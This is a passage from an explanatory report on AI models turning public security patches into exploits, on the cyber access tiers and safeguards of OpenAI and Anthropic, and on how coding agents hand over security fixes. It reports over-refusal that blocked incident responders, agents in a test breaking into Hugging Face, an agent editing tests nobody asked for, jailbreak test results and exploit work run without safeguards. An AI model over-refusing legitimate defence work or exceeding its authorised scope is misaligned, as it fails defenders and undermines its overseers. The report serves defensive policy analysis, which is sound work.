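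If so, Mythos Preview turned 8 of its 14 PoCs into exploits (57%), and Opus 4.8 turned 2 of its 11 (18%). With so few flaws, a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The models would also have started from partly different flaws, though Mythos Preview's extra ones were probably harder. If the models instead shared their PoCs, Mythos Preview got four times as many exploits from the same starting points. Opus 4.8 also struggled to exploit flaws on Windows, where it triggered 15 but couldn't exploit any of them.

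So a PoC helps an attacker more if they use a stronger model, at least when they have no other information about the flaw. Suppose a PoC leaks from a private bug report before there is a patch. Without the leak, the attacker would have little chance of exploiting that particular flaw. Based on the figures above, the leak would raise that chance to about 18% with Opus 4.8 and 57% with Mythos Preview.

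Once the patch is public, the same PoC may help Mythos Preview very little, because the model could usually write its own within 40 minutes. It would still help Opus 4.5, which wrote only two PoCs from 18 patches, but that model couldn't turn either into an exploit. Protecting a PoC therefore matters most before the patch comes out.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber also seems to exploit a large share of the flaws it can trigger. It reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and developed 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is about 55%, close to Mythos Preview's rate on Firefox, though the flaws were in different software.

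### Six Firefox releases and a downloadable model

Anthropic tested one part of Firefox with models it controls, while Epoch AI attacked the whole browser with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai was worried about the model's hacking ability and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores about as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

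*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, in which the model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. Such an attack could also steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The model could use only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

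GLM-5.3 also had to do some of the work that Anthropic had done for its models. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Epoch told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then gave it no further help. It had to identify which changes fixed security flaws, although Mozilla had described those changes as ordinary improvements. No provider's safeguards blocked the work.

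The model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each version was current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who began on release day and needed the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days, on average, before the next release. Mozilla's roughly weekly releases are therefore a big improvement on waiting a month, but too slow to prevent this attack.

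#### What the $1,000 price leaves out

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. Some of that paid for preliminary tests and for building a realistic offline copy of the environment. A criminal might skip some of this work, but would probably have to pay for failed experiments too.

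Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That description fits someone who spends $1,000, but hardly someone who first spends $100,000. The $1,000 figure is a fair estimate of the cost for an attacker who already has a working set-up and wants to attack the next release. If somebody shared or sold that set-up, the estimate would apply to many other people too.

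#### The flaw that wasn't in any patch

As well as the public fixes, the attacks on the most recent versions needed an unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's normal protections. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

An attacker repeating the test on later versions may therefore need to find another such flaw, and $1,000 might not be enough. The published fixes still helped the model, which would otherwise have needed a second unpublished flaw. Keeping fixes private might have stopped these attacks or made them more expensive, but it wouldn't have removed the flaw that Mozilla didn't know about.

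#### The failure on Chrome

Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, but none succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, as a candidate.

Proofpoint found that real attackers had already exploited Chrome flaws whose fixes were public but unreleased. Epoch's failure suggests that Chrome was a harder target than Firefox for this model in this set-up. It doesn't show whether the difference came from the browser's defences, the time it took to ship fixes, or the flaws that were public during the test.

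#### Epoch's advice to software developers

Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the stable version faster. They also suggest not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

The drawback of the last suggestion is that when a developer holds back one of two finished fixes, users stay exposed to anyone who has found that flaw independently. A delay of a few days may be reasonable, but a month is hard to justify. A project that can keep both fixes private until release day doesn't face this choice, though private fixes bring the difficulties that rclone and the Linux kernel have run into. Xiao and colleagues also want faster patching, but they think reducing the number of bugs is a more lasting solution, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages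 that prevent many memory errors.

### An attacker's system for web applications

Anthropic and Epoch ran their experiments on their own machines. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, found evidence that a real attacker had automated the same kind of work. It published the finding in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 16 November 2026.

The system, called exploit_agent, was on an attacker's server that had been left open to the internet. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), it used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch, draft an attack on any likely flaw, and run the attack automatically. The server also contained data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

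The attacker may have stolen the data without exploit_agent, since the server also held other attack tools, including scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping control of hacked websites. The stolen data shows that the attacker broke into some sites, and exploit_agent shows that they wanted to attack through patches, but neither shows how many break-ins, if any, began with a patch. A link between one victim and one exploit that the system had written would be much better evidence.

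Descriptions of the discovery differ on this point. Riley writes that attackers "have used" the system to turn patches into exploits, while *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a system designed to do so. The second wording is safer when the question is whether the system succeeded.

Google's analysts put the current threat at a stage that still involves at least one human operator, according to *Google*, Mancini's (2026) news story for The Hill. Yet Google announced the report under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), and its statement described attackers building exploits from software updates "all without human involvement". Both descriptions can be true if a person sets up the system and the software then does the rest. The settings for exploit_agent include a comment in Russian on where to enter the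 access keys, so its author clearly expected a person to do that part of the installation.

Despite these doubts, the discovery is a real change, because two months earlier Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems deployed against real targets. Web applications are also a plausible target for such a system, since they have no browser sandbox to get past and Zhao and colleagues had already found that older models could reproduce many flaws in them.

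### PaperCut and Google's exploitation statistics

The evidence of successful attacks is better for PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, but the patches' role is less clear. Attackers were using two flaws in its servers in late August, before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a separate campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the internal network within minutes.

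Riley reports that the attackers in that campaign are believed to have built their exploits with language models. Disclosure probably helped them, since the campaign came so soon afterwards, but the case doesn't show whether they needed the patch, a written description or somebody else's exploit.

Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to search for new ones, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to study. Anthropic's experiments fit this explanation, since each model had one small set of changes to examine. But attackers can exploit a patched flaw on fewer machines each day as users install the update, whereas an unpatched flaw leaves every machine that runs the program exposed.

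National or worldwide statistics might show whether attackers are making that choice. In September, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation records that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and what types they discover. This claim is broader than the one about patches. For example, if AI helps people find twice as many flaws, attackers may exploit more of them without ever looking at a patch.

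To separate the two effects, Google would need to know when each fix became public, when the first attack began and what the attacker had seen by then. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that public records seldom include even the date of the patch. Establishing what an attacker had seen is harder still, unless someone leaves a server open, as exploit_agent's operator did.

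## What AI companies allow coding agents to produce

Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's models before asking them to attack Firefox and Windows. Most customers can't do that, so the company's **output policy**, its rules on what its models will produce, for whom and under what conditions, determines what a coding agent will write for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both let ordinary customers ask for a security patch but are more cautious about the evidence that often comes with one.

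Several layers of software enforce these rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them for Astra, a model released in September. OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain requests. A fast classifier also checks each conversation for cybersecurity content and passes anything relevant to a second model, which can block the answer. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account, for example for repeated requests for chained exploits. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI can also apply a stricter setting that blocks most work with both defensive and offensive uses, so two people who type the same request may get different answers.

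### OpenAI's defaults and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's programme for vetted users, Trusted Access for Cyber, is based on the idea that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). By June, approved users could do many kinds of defensive work with the general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI reserved exploit development for a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could require further approval.

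In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

Astra followed on 3 September. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the default version will review and patch code, among other tasks, but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits.

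OpenAI measured how often its models completed various security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | Astra, default | Astra with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chaining exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not given | 3.5% |

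With Blue, both models completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Astra also created 92% of the PoCs with Blue, so a lack of skill can't explain why it created so few by default. OpenAI chose these tasks to check that its safeguards don't prevent useful defensive work, and by that measure the default settings stop almost all the PoC work that a defender might want. Two days before the release, OpenAI had warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect "more friction than we ultimately intend".

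The tier descriptions don't make clear which tier covers a PoC. OpenAI listed exploit validation under Red, but in its tests Blue was enough for about nine in ten PoC requests. Blue barely changed the results for advanced requests, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them under Red. So in practice the line between the tiers falls somewhere between demonstrating one flaw and building a complete attack.

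Blue now covers less than those figures suggest. Under OpenAI's access rules at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but on GPT-6 Astra only for organisations also approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red itself. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so Astra's 92% doesn't apply to a volunteer maintainer working alone. Even organisations with Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November for finding and validating exploitable flaws.

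Approved engineers get the same refusals as everyone else until an administrator enables Daybreak. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, each user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default.

Approved users may test only systems that they own or operate, or that they have explicit permission to test. OpenAI forbids dual-use activity that is malicious, unauthorised or "in excess of granted authorization". This resembles the ordinary rule for human security testers, who may attack only the systems their client has authorised them to test.

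### Anthropic's three tiers and Mythos

In July 2026, Anthropic divided the work that its safeguards blocked into two categories. The first, "prohibited use", covered activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, and Anthropic would not unblock these for verified users. It put vulnerability exploitation in the second, "high risk dual use", because defenders sometimes need it.

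Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the system that replaced a single level of verified access in October.

| Tier | What it adds | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
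| Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

All three tiers include the Mythos models, which Anthropic used to offer only to selected organisations. A bug bounty hunter with a paid account can now apply to use them by showing a government ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The models' safeguards depend on the tier, so someone with Defense Access can use Mythos to check a bug but would need an organisation with Red Team Access to develop an exploit.

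Anthropic asks for much more evidence at that level. A testing firm might show that it was recently credited with finding a catalogued vulnerability, while a company's in-house team must document its security programme and name the person who leads its tests. Both must attest that they run background checks and control the computers their staff use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for securing important software, move to this tier without a new review for current models.

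Some applicants may be rejected for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment and "the risk that access could be compelled" as factors. Microsoft had the same concern when it restricted its sharing of proof-of-concept code in 2025. Both companies reduce the risk of a leak but disadvantage some honest defenders, who can't change the laws of the country where they work.

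Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to check for misuse. This makes the programme harder to use for a maintainer who has promised to keep a flaw under embargo, because another company then holds a copy of the discussion. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work.

### The same four requests

Suppose the badge program's author learns about the missing length check and asks a coding agent for help. The companies' rules are clear about only some of the likely requests.

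| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Patch this bug | Available by default | Available by default for known issues |
| Write a failing test | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reproduce this crash | Not mentioned, though Blue covers checking a patch | Not mentioned, though Defense Access covers validating a vulnerability |
| Write an exploit | Astra refuses by default; Blue allows most PoCs on some models, and Red covers more advanced work | Safeguards may block it by default; Red Team Access covers exploit development |

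The failing test is the hardest case to classify, because it contains a record with a forty-letter name, and that record is also the whole PoC. The access rules don't specify whether the test counts as part of a patch, which every customer can have, or as a PoC exploit, which Astra will refuse to give almost everyone without special access. OpenAI does quote one instruction about tests, similar to one it gives Astra in Codex, but it is about tidiness. The agent should "avoid creating excessive test files".

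An author who asks an agent to "reproduce this crash" may already have a crashing file from a bug report and want the agent to run it on the old and new versions. This gives nobody a new way to attack the program, because the person who sent the file already has it. Or the author may have only a description and want the agent to create the file, which does produce something new. A policy could easily allow the first and restrict the second, but neither company draws this distinction. Anthropic warned in October that its safeguards might interrupt "exploit validation" on the default models, which could cover both. An agent might therefore write a patch for a maintainer and then decline to run the reporter's PoC against it.

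It is also unclear how far default users may go in looking for bugs. In the October version of its page, Anthropic said that anyone could use its general models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. By December, the page listed only reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts. Anthropic may only have shortened the text, since a code review that ignored vulnerabilities would be of little use.

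Permission is harder to define for open-source code than for a server, whose owner can agree to a test. Anyone may download cohttp or the Linux kernel and run it on their own machine, so a stranger can truthfully say that they are attacking only a system they own. Any flaw they find will also be present on other machines running the same code. OpenAI's rule would bar them from exploiting it there, but it doesn't cover how much an agent should help before then.

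OpenAI and Anthropic both pay close attention to who can use their models, but neither gives guidance on what an approved user should do with a finished PoC. A security firm may serve clients under either company's scheme, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) limits model access to the firm, and Anthropic lets clients of a managed service receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A findings report could still contain a working PoC, which the client could publish. An approved maintainer could also commit a reproducer to a public repository weeks before users get the fix, as V8's developers did with their tests in 2021. Identity checks don't prevent legitimate users from making that kind of mistake.

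### Judging what a request would produce

Both companies' access programmes depend heavily on who the user is. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes that a refusal policy should consider the effect an answer would have. Irregular is an AI security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded its research.

Irregular gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: collecting credentials from a cloud system and deleting its logs. The models refused one request and complied with the other purely because of the purpose the user stated.

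Under Irregular's framework, an assessor ignores the stated purpose and rates each request as low, moderate or high on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
- how severe and how likely the harm would be if the user wanted to attack someone;
- how much technical expertise the answer would supply;
- how much it would improve the user's defences;
- how often legitimate users ask for something similar.

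For the cloud example, Irregular's experts thought the answer would carry out core steps of an attack. They rated the risk as moderate and the complexity as low to moderate, saw limited defensive benefit, and thought legitimate users would rarely ask for it. To turn these ratings into a decision, a company could use a strict policy that Irregular describes, which allows a request only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. This policy would refuse both versions of the cloud request. Irregular acknowledges that it would also block many useful defensive requests, and offers a decision tree using all five scales as an alternative.

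The scales help with requests that the companies' rules don't cover. A failing test for the badge program would carry out only a small part of an attack and take little expertise, and developers ask for such tests every day. The test's defensive benefit is also high. An exploit that takes control of a customer's computer would rate much higher on the first three scales, and most maintainers don't need one to check a fix. So a company could allow the test and refuse the exploit without deciding whether the test counts as a PoC.

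But the answer depends on the program. If a dozen people use it to print badges, the risk is low and even the strict policy allows the test. If the same check is missing from a browser with a billion users, a test that triggers the flaw could help someone do far more damage. The strict policy might then refuse the test to the browser's own developers, who need it most. The risk also falls once users have installed the fix, which the agent may have no way to check. Irregular considers how quickly harm could follow from a request, but it rates each prompt without the rest of the conversation or the user's history.

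Verified access could supply some of that missing information. Irregular distrusts stated intent because malicious users can hide theirs, but an identity check is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. A company could use Irregular's ratings to decide which requests need verification. It would also make sense to keep Anthropic's ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose, since an announced plan to extort a hospital is a good reason to refuse, even though a user's claim to be a defender proves very little.

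The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, so two careful assessors might well disagree about whether a regression test for a serious kernel flaw has moderate or high risk. Experts would have to label many examples before software could apply the framework to live requests.

### Refusals that stopped legitimate work

In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vaughan (2026), writing second-hand on a blog about Codex, reports that these safeguards stopped Hugging Face's incident responders from using commercial frontier models to analyse the attack logs, because the logs contained real exploit data. The responders instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers to reconstruct a timeline of 17,000 events. The account describes a clear case of over-refusal, because the responders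 were trying to understand an attack that had already happened.

Both companies now list incident response among the uses of their first tier, which helps organizations that have already applied. An organization that discovers a break-in on a Saturday and then applies to Anthropic may wait two days for a decision, if the review meets its target, while the attackers still have access to its systems.

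Some refusals are harder to judge. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April for help finding "interesting patterns" in new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a developer's work. Claude Code blocked the request. It sounds harmless, but a security researcher might look for such patterns to find ways of misusing the options, and a classifier would have little besides the request itself to judge by.

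Approved researchers also had requests refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for specialised security work, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models in general.

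None of these accounts shows how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work in everyday use. The closest figure is Astra's 2.4% on PoC creation, which comes from tasks that OpenAI selected. It would be more useful to know how often requests fail when maintainers ask an agent to fix a bug and show that the fix works. OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate this from their own records, perhaps by asking blocked users what they were trying to do and checking a sample.

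The number of refusals may also overstate how much output they prevent. The Hugging Face team finished its analysis with another model, and Madhavapeddy did the same after Claude Fable declined to test the cohttp flaw. Both were defenders, but an attacker could switch models just as easily, and the company that had refused could then no longer see what the attacker was doing.

### Harmful requests that get through

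OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in Astra's system card leave out the classifiers that also screen live traffic. If these tests did too, harmful requests succeed less often in practice than the figures imply. Sol's result still suggests that the model alone would have been a weak barrier a few months earlier. OpenAI's automated searches found new ways to get help with exploit development from Astra, which OpenAI then worked to block. Four outside firms found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

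In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents on harmful requests with no explicit sign of intent. They found that checking each step of an agent's work caught considerably more of these requests than checking only the initial request, but still missed some.

A provider isn't always wrong to allow an attack. Epoch AI attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3 as legitimate research, and no provider's safeguards blocked the attacks. Refusing would have stopped a useful test. But a criminal could have made the same request, and the provider would have needed something like a verified-user programme to tell the two apart.

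Such a programme works only while a company controls access to its model. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it on rented computers, where nobody checks their identity or reads their requests. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones at hacking, as Barry's estimate suggests, the rules on a new closed model can keep its abilities from unverified users for about six months. That is long enough to be useful if defenders get access first and spend the time fixing bugs, which gives companies a reason to approve maintainers quickly.

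## What a coding agent should hand over with a security fix

A maintainer with full access to a model still has to decide what a coding agent should produce alongside a patch, and who should see it. The patch alone isn't enough, because several studies in 2026 found that many patches written by agents stop a known attack without removing the flaw.

### The FLAWED study

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, published by the password-manager company 1Password in August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. These were Copy Fail and one flaw each in Chrome, the mail server Exim and three other programs. All six became public between March and May, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose fixes involved several files, functions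 or routes through the code.

Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, 20 for each combination of three working set-ups and nine prompts. Some prompts gave wrong information about the flaw's cause. The researchers dropped 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real patch.

| Outcome | Share of the remaining 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
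| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), an update from October, reports that the share of clean fixes rose only to 31% when the models had correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong.

More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous component but left it in place. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which may stop the attack in the proof of concept, but another input might still get through. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

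The percentages are unreliable. The two models graded each other's patches as well as their own. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique by flyingpenguin, points out that the paper itself reports that the grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the graders judged patches against the Linux maintainers' first fix, which contained a small error that the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reintroduced that error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

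Other weaknesses may have made the models look worse than they are. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide by Wheeler, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. In that review, 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that the paper criticised, but the firm acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

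So 26% is a poor estimate of how a well-run agent would do on an ordinary bug. More careful studies have also found a gap between blocking an exploit and repairing a flaw, so that finding is better established.

### What one crashing input can prove

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) checked patches for 112 old bugs against the tests the projects' developers had added with their own fixes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked patches for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, testing each one with many related crashing inputs, many valid inputs and the project's ordinary tests.

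| | Blocked the original PoC | Also passed the fuller checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Le and colleagues' study | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, in PatchBench | 97.2% | 59.2% |

Both fuller checks are demanding. A developer's test can reject a reasonable patch that follows a different design, and Shen and colleagues chose only flaws whose cause was somewhere other than where the program crashed. But even if half of the failures were unfair, a maintainer who relied on the PoC alone would still accept many bad patches.

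In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, sometimes packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the packing, but the agent added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped that crash and did not protect the other functions that read badly packed arguments.

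A patch can also reject valid input. Le and colleagues describe a PHP function for making lists of numbers that crashed on certain mixtures of input types. Refusing all mixtures would stop the crash, but PHP is meant to accept some of them. The developers' test caught the mistake by making a valid call and checking the result.

An agent given a PoC won't necessarily fix the bug correctly. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 readable PoCs for bugs in Go programs, the share of its patches that blocked the PoCs rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. For C and C++ bugs, where most PoCs were unreadable data files and the agent already had a crash record, providing the PoC changed neither figure.

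Attacking the patch repeatedly seems to help more. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a patch and another tried to get round it. In 41 of 101 runs, the patch blocked the first exploit but the second agent found another way to exploit the flaw, which the first agent then had to block too. Against attacks that neither agent had seen, the final patches blocked 84.7% on average, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass.

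Starting from one working attack accounted for 2.7 points of that gain, which could easily be due to chance, partly because runs that never produced an accepted patch scored zero. The repeated attacks added 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The whole process cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single pass.

For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers had attacks that still worked after the developers' official fix. Developers later closed 14 of those gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. An agent testing its own patch could find such a gap and produce an input that works on fully updated machines. That input needs more protection than the one in the original bug report.

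### Proofs of vulnerability in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalists entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. The competition rewarded systems directly for submitting a "proof of vulnerability", which it defined as input data that reproduces the crash in a test harness.

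Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes these proofs as the foundation of the scoring because they showed that someone could trigger the flaw. A patch was worth substantially more than a discovery alone, and a proof combined with a patch earned significantly more points, so teams had a reason to demonstrate a flaw and then repair it. The AIxCC scoring guide (2025) provided for automatic verification and for audits after the round.

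The final had 48 challenges in 23 projects. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 flaws and successfully applied 19 patches. DARPA said a task cost about $152 on average, and its programme manager saw evidence that finding a flaw may help a system patch it.

Proofs made automatic scoring possible but didn't guarantee good patches. Shen and colleagues later ran the top three systems on PatchBench. The best, Atlantis, blocked the original PoC in 92.0% of tasks but solved only 48.4%.

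The competition's results show how proofs help to check a system's work, but not how safe it is to publish them. This is because the organisers planted flaws in copies of the software and, according to DARPA, never put them in the public code, while any previously unknown flaws in the real code went through responsible disclosure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI send to maintainers

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. Its reports typically include the likely impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the flaw or a PoC where possible. OpenAI may also supply a ready-made environment to run it in. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately. OpenAI avoids public issue trackers by default and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It sets no fixed deadline, but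 it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* puts more emphasis on patches and workload. A human researcher generally confirms each finding, and Anthropic labels it as AI-discovered. Anthropic includes any possible patch its tools produce, labels its source, and offers to help turn it into a production-quality fix. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. The policy doesn't list a PoC as part of a report, though Anthropic's Firefox reports included test cases.

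Maintainers still have a large backlog. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, but thousands of flaws remain unpatched, and protecting users from them now depends on Anthropic, its partner firms and the maintainers keeping the reports secret. In June, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without appearing on Anthropic's public list.

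OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme seems to use both public and private channels. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests (proposed changes) and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week, with many more findings still going through coordinated disclosure. Pull requests and issues are usually public, though some of these probably dealt with ordinary bugs.

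### One bug and four ways to hand over the fix

Suppose the badge program is a public project that thousands of offices use. Someone privately tells the maintainer that long names make it crash, but sends no file that demonstrates the bug. The maintainer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent writes a record with a long name, confirms that it crashes the old version, and adds the missing length check. It could then hand over its work in four ways.

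| What the agent hands over | What the maintainer can check | What outsiders learn, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | Whether the change looks right and the old tests still pass | The missing check, once the patch is public |
| Patch and a test of the corrected behaviour | Also whether the program handles the test's names correctly | The missing check and the test's records, once both are public |
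| Patch, with the crashing record sent privately | The change, the old tests, and whether the original crash is gone | The missing check, once the patch is public; the record only if someone publishes or leaks it |
| Patch, test and crashing record in a public pull request | All of the above, with help from anyone who reads it | Everything, before the maintainer has reviewed the patch |

A patch alone is enough for the badge program, because anyone can see what the new line does. It would not have been enough for mruby, where the agent's check looked sensible but was in the wrong place. To test such a patch, a maintainer would have to recreate an input the agent had already made.

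**A test of the corrected behaviour** can reveal a lot or very little, depending on its input. A test checking that a 16-letter name still prints gives an attacker almost nothing, since the old version prints it too. It would catch a patch that rejects every name longer than ten letters, but it can't show that the flaw is gone. A test that shows this needs a name of 17 letters or more, which also triggers the flaw in unpatched copies. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, note that developers' tests can also indicate where the root cause lies and how best to fix it, which would help an attacker as well as a reviewer.

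The agent could put its tests of valid names in the patch and keep the overlong record separate. The harmless tests can still be useful even if they are the only ones published. PHP's developers, for example, used a valid call to catch patches that were too strict.

If the agent privately gives the maintainer a record that crashes the program, the maintainer can run the old attack on the versions before and after the patch. This tests only one input, so the maintainer should also ask whether the agent tried to get around its own patch, and what it found. People who maintain modified copies of the program don't get the record unless the maintainer sends it to them.

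A public pull request brings in more reviewers, and someone who knows the code well may notice a mistake that the maintainer and the agent both missed. But it starts the patch gap earlier. If review takes three days and the release follows six days later, outsiders have a record that triggers the bug for nine days before anyone can install the fix. That hardly matters if the bug only spoils one badge, but it matters a lot if a bad record can take over an office computer.

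An agent may also publish a test that nobody asked for. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, Claude Code rewrote an existing test to cover the flaw it had just fixed, and its edits clashed with the developers' own test. Such clashes affected about 32% of cases in one full run of the experiment. A maintainer who wants the test kept private should say so before letting an agent open a pull request, and should check which files the agent has changed.

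Researchers have measured parts of this comparison: how a PoC affects an agent's patches, how many bad patches a single PoC misses, and how often a model can write a PoC from a patch alone. None of the studies described here gave maintainers the four packages and counted how many bad patches they accepted, and none measured how many attacks followed each kind of publication. The advice to separate harmless tests from crashing inputs is therefore inferred from related evidence.

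The first of those missing experiments would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give reviewers a mix of good and bad patches, supply the crashing input for half the patches, and see whether it helped the reviewers reject the bad ones.

### The argument for withholding the crashing input

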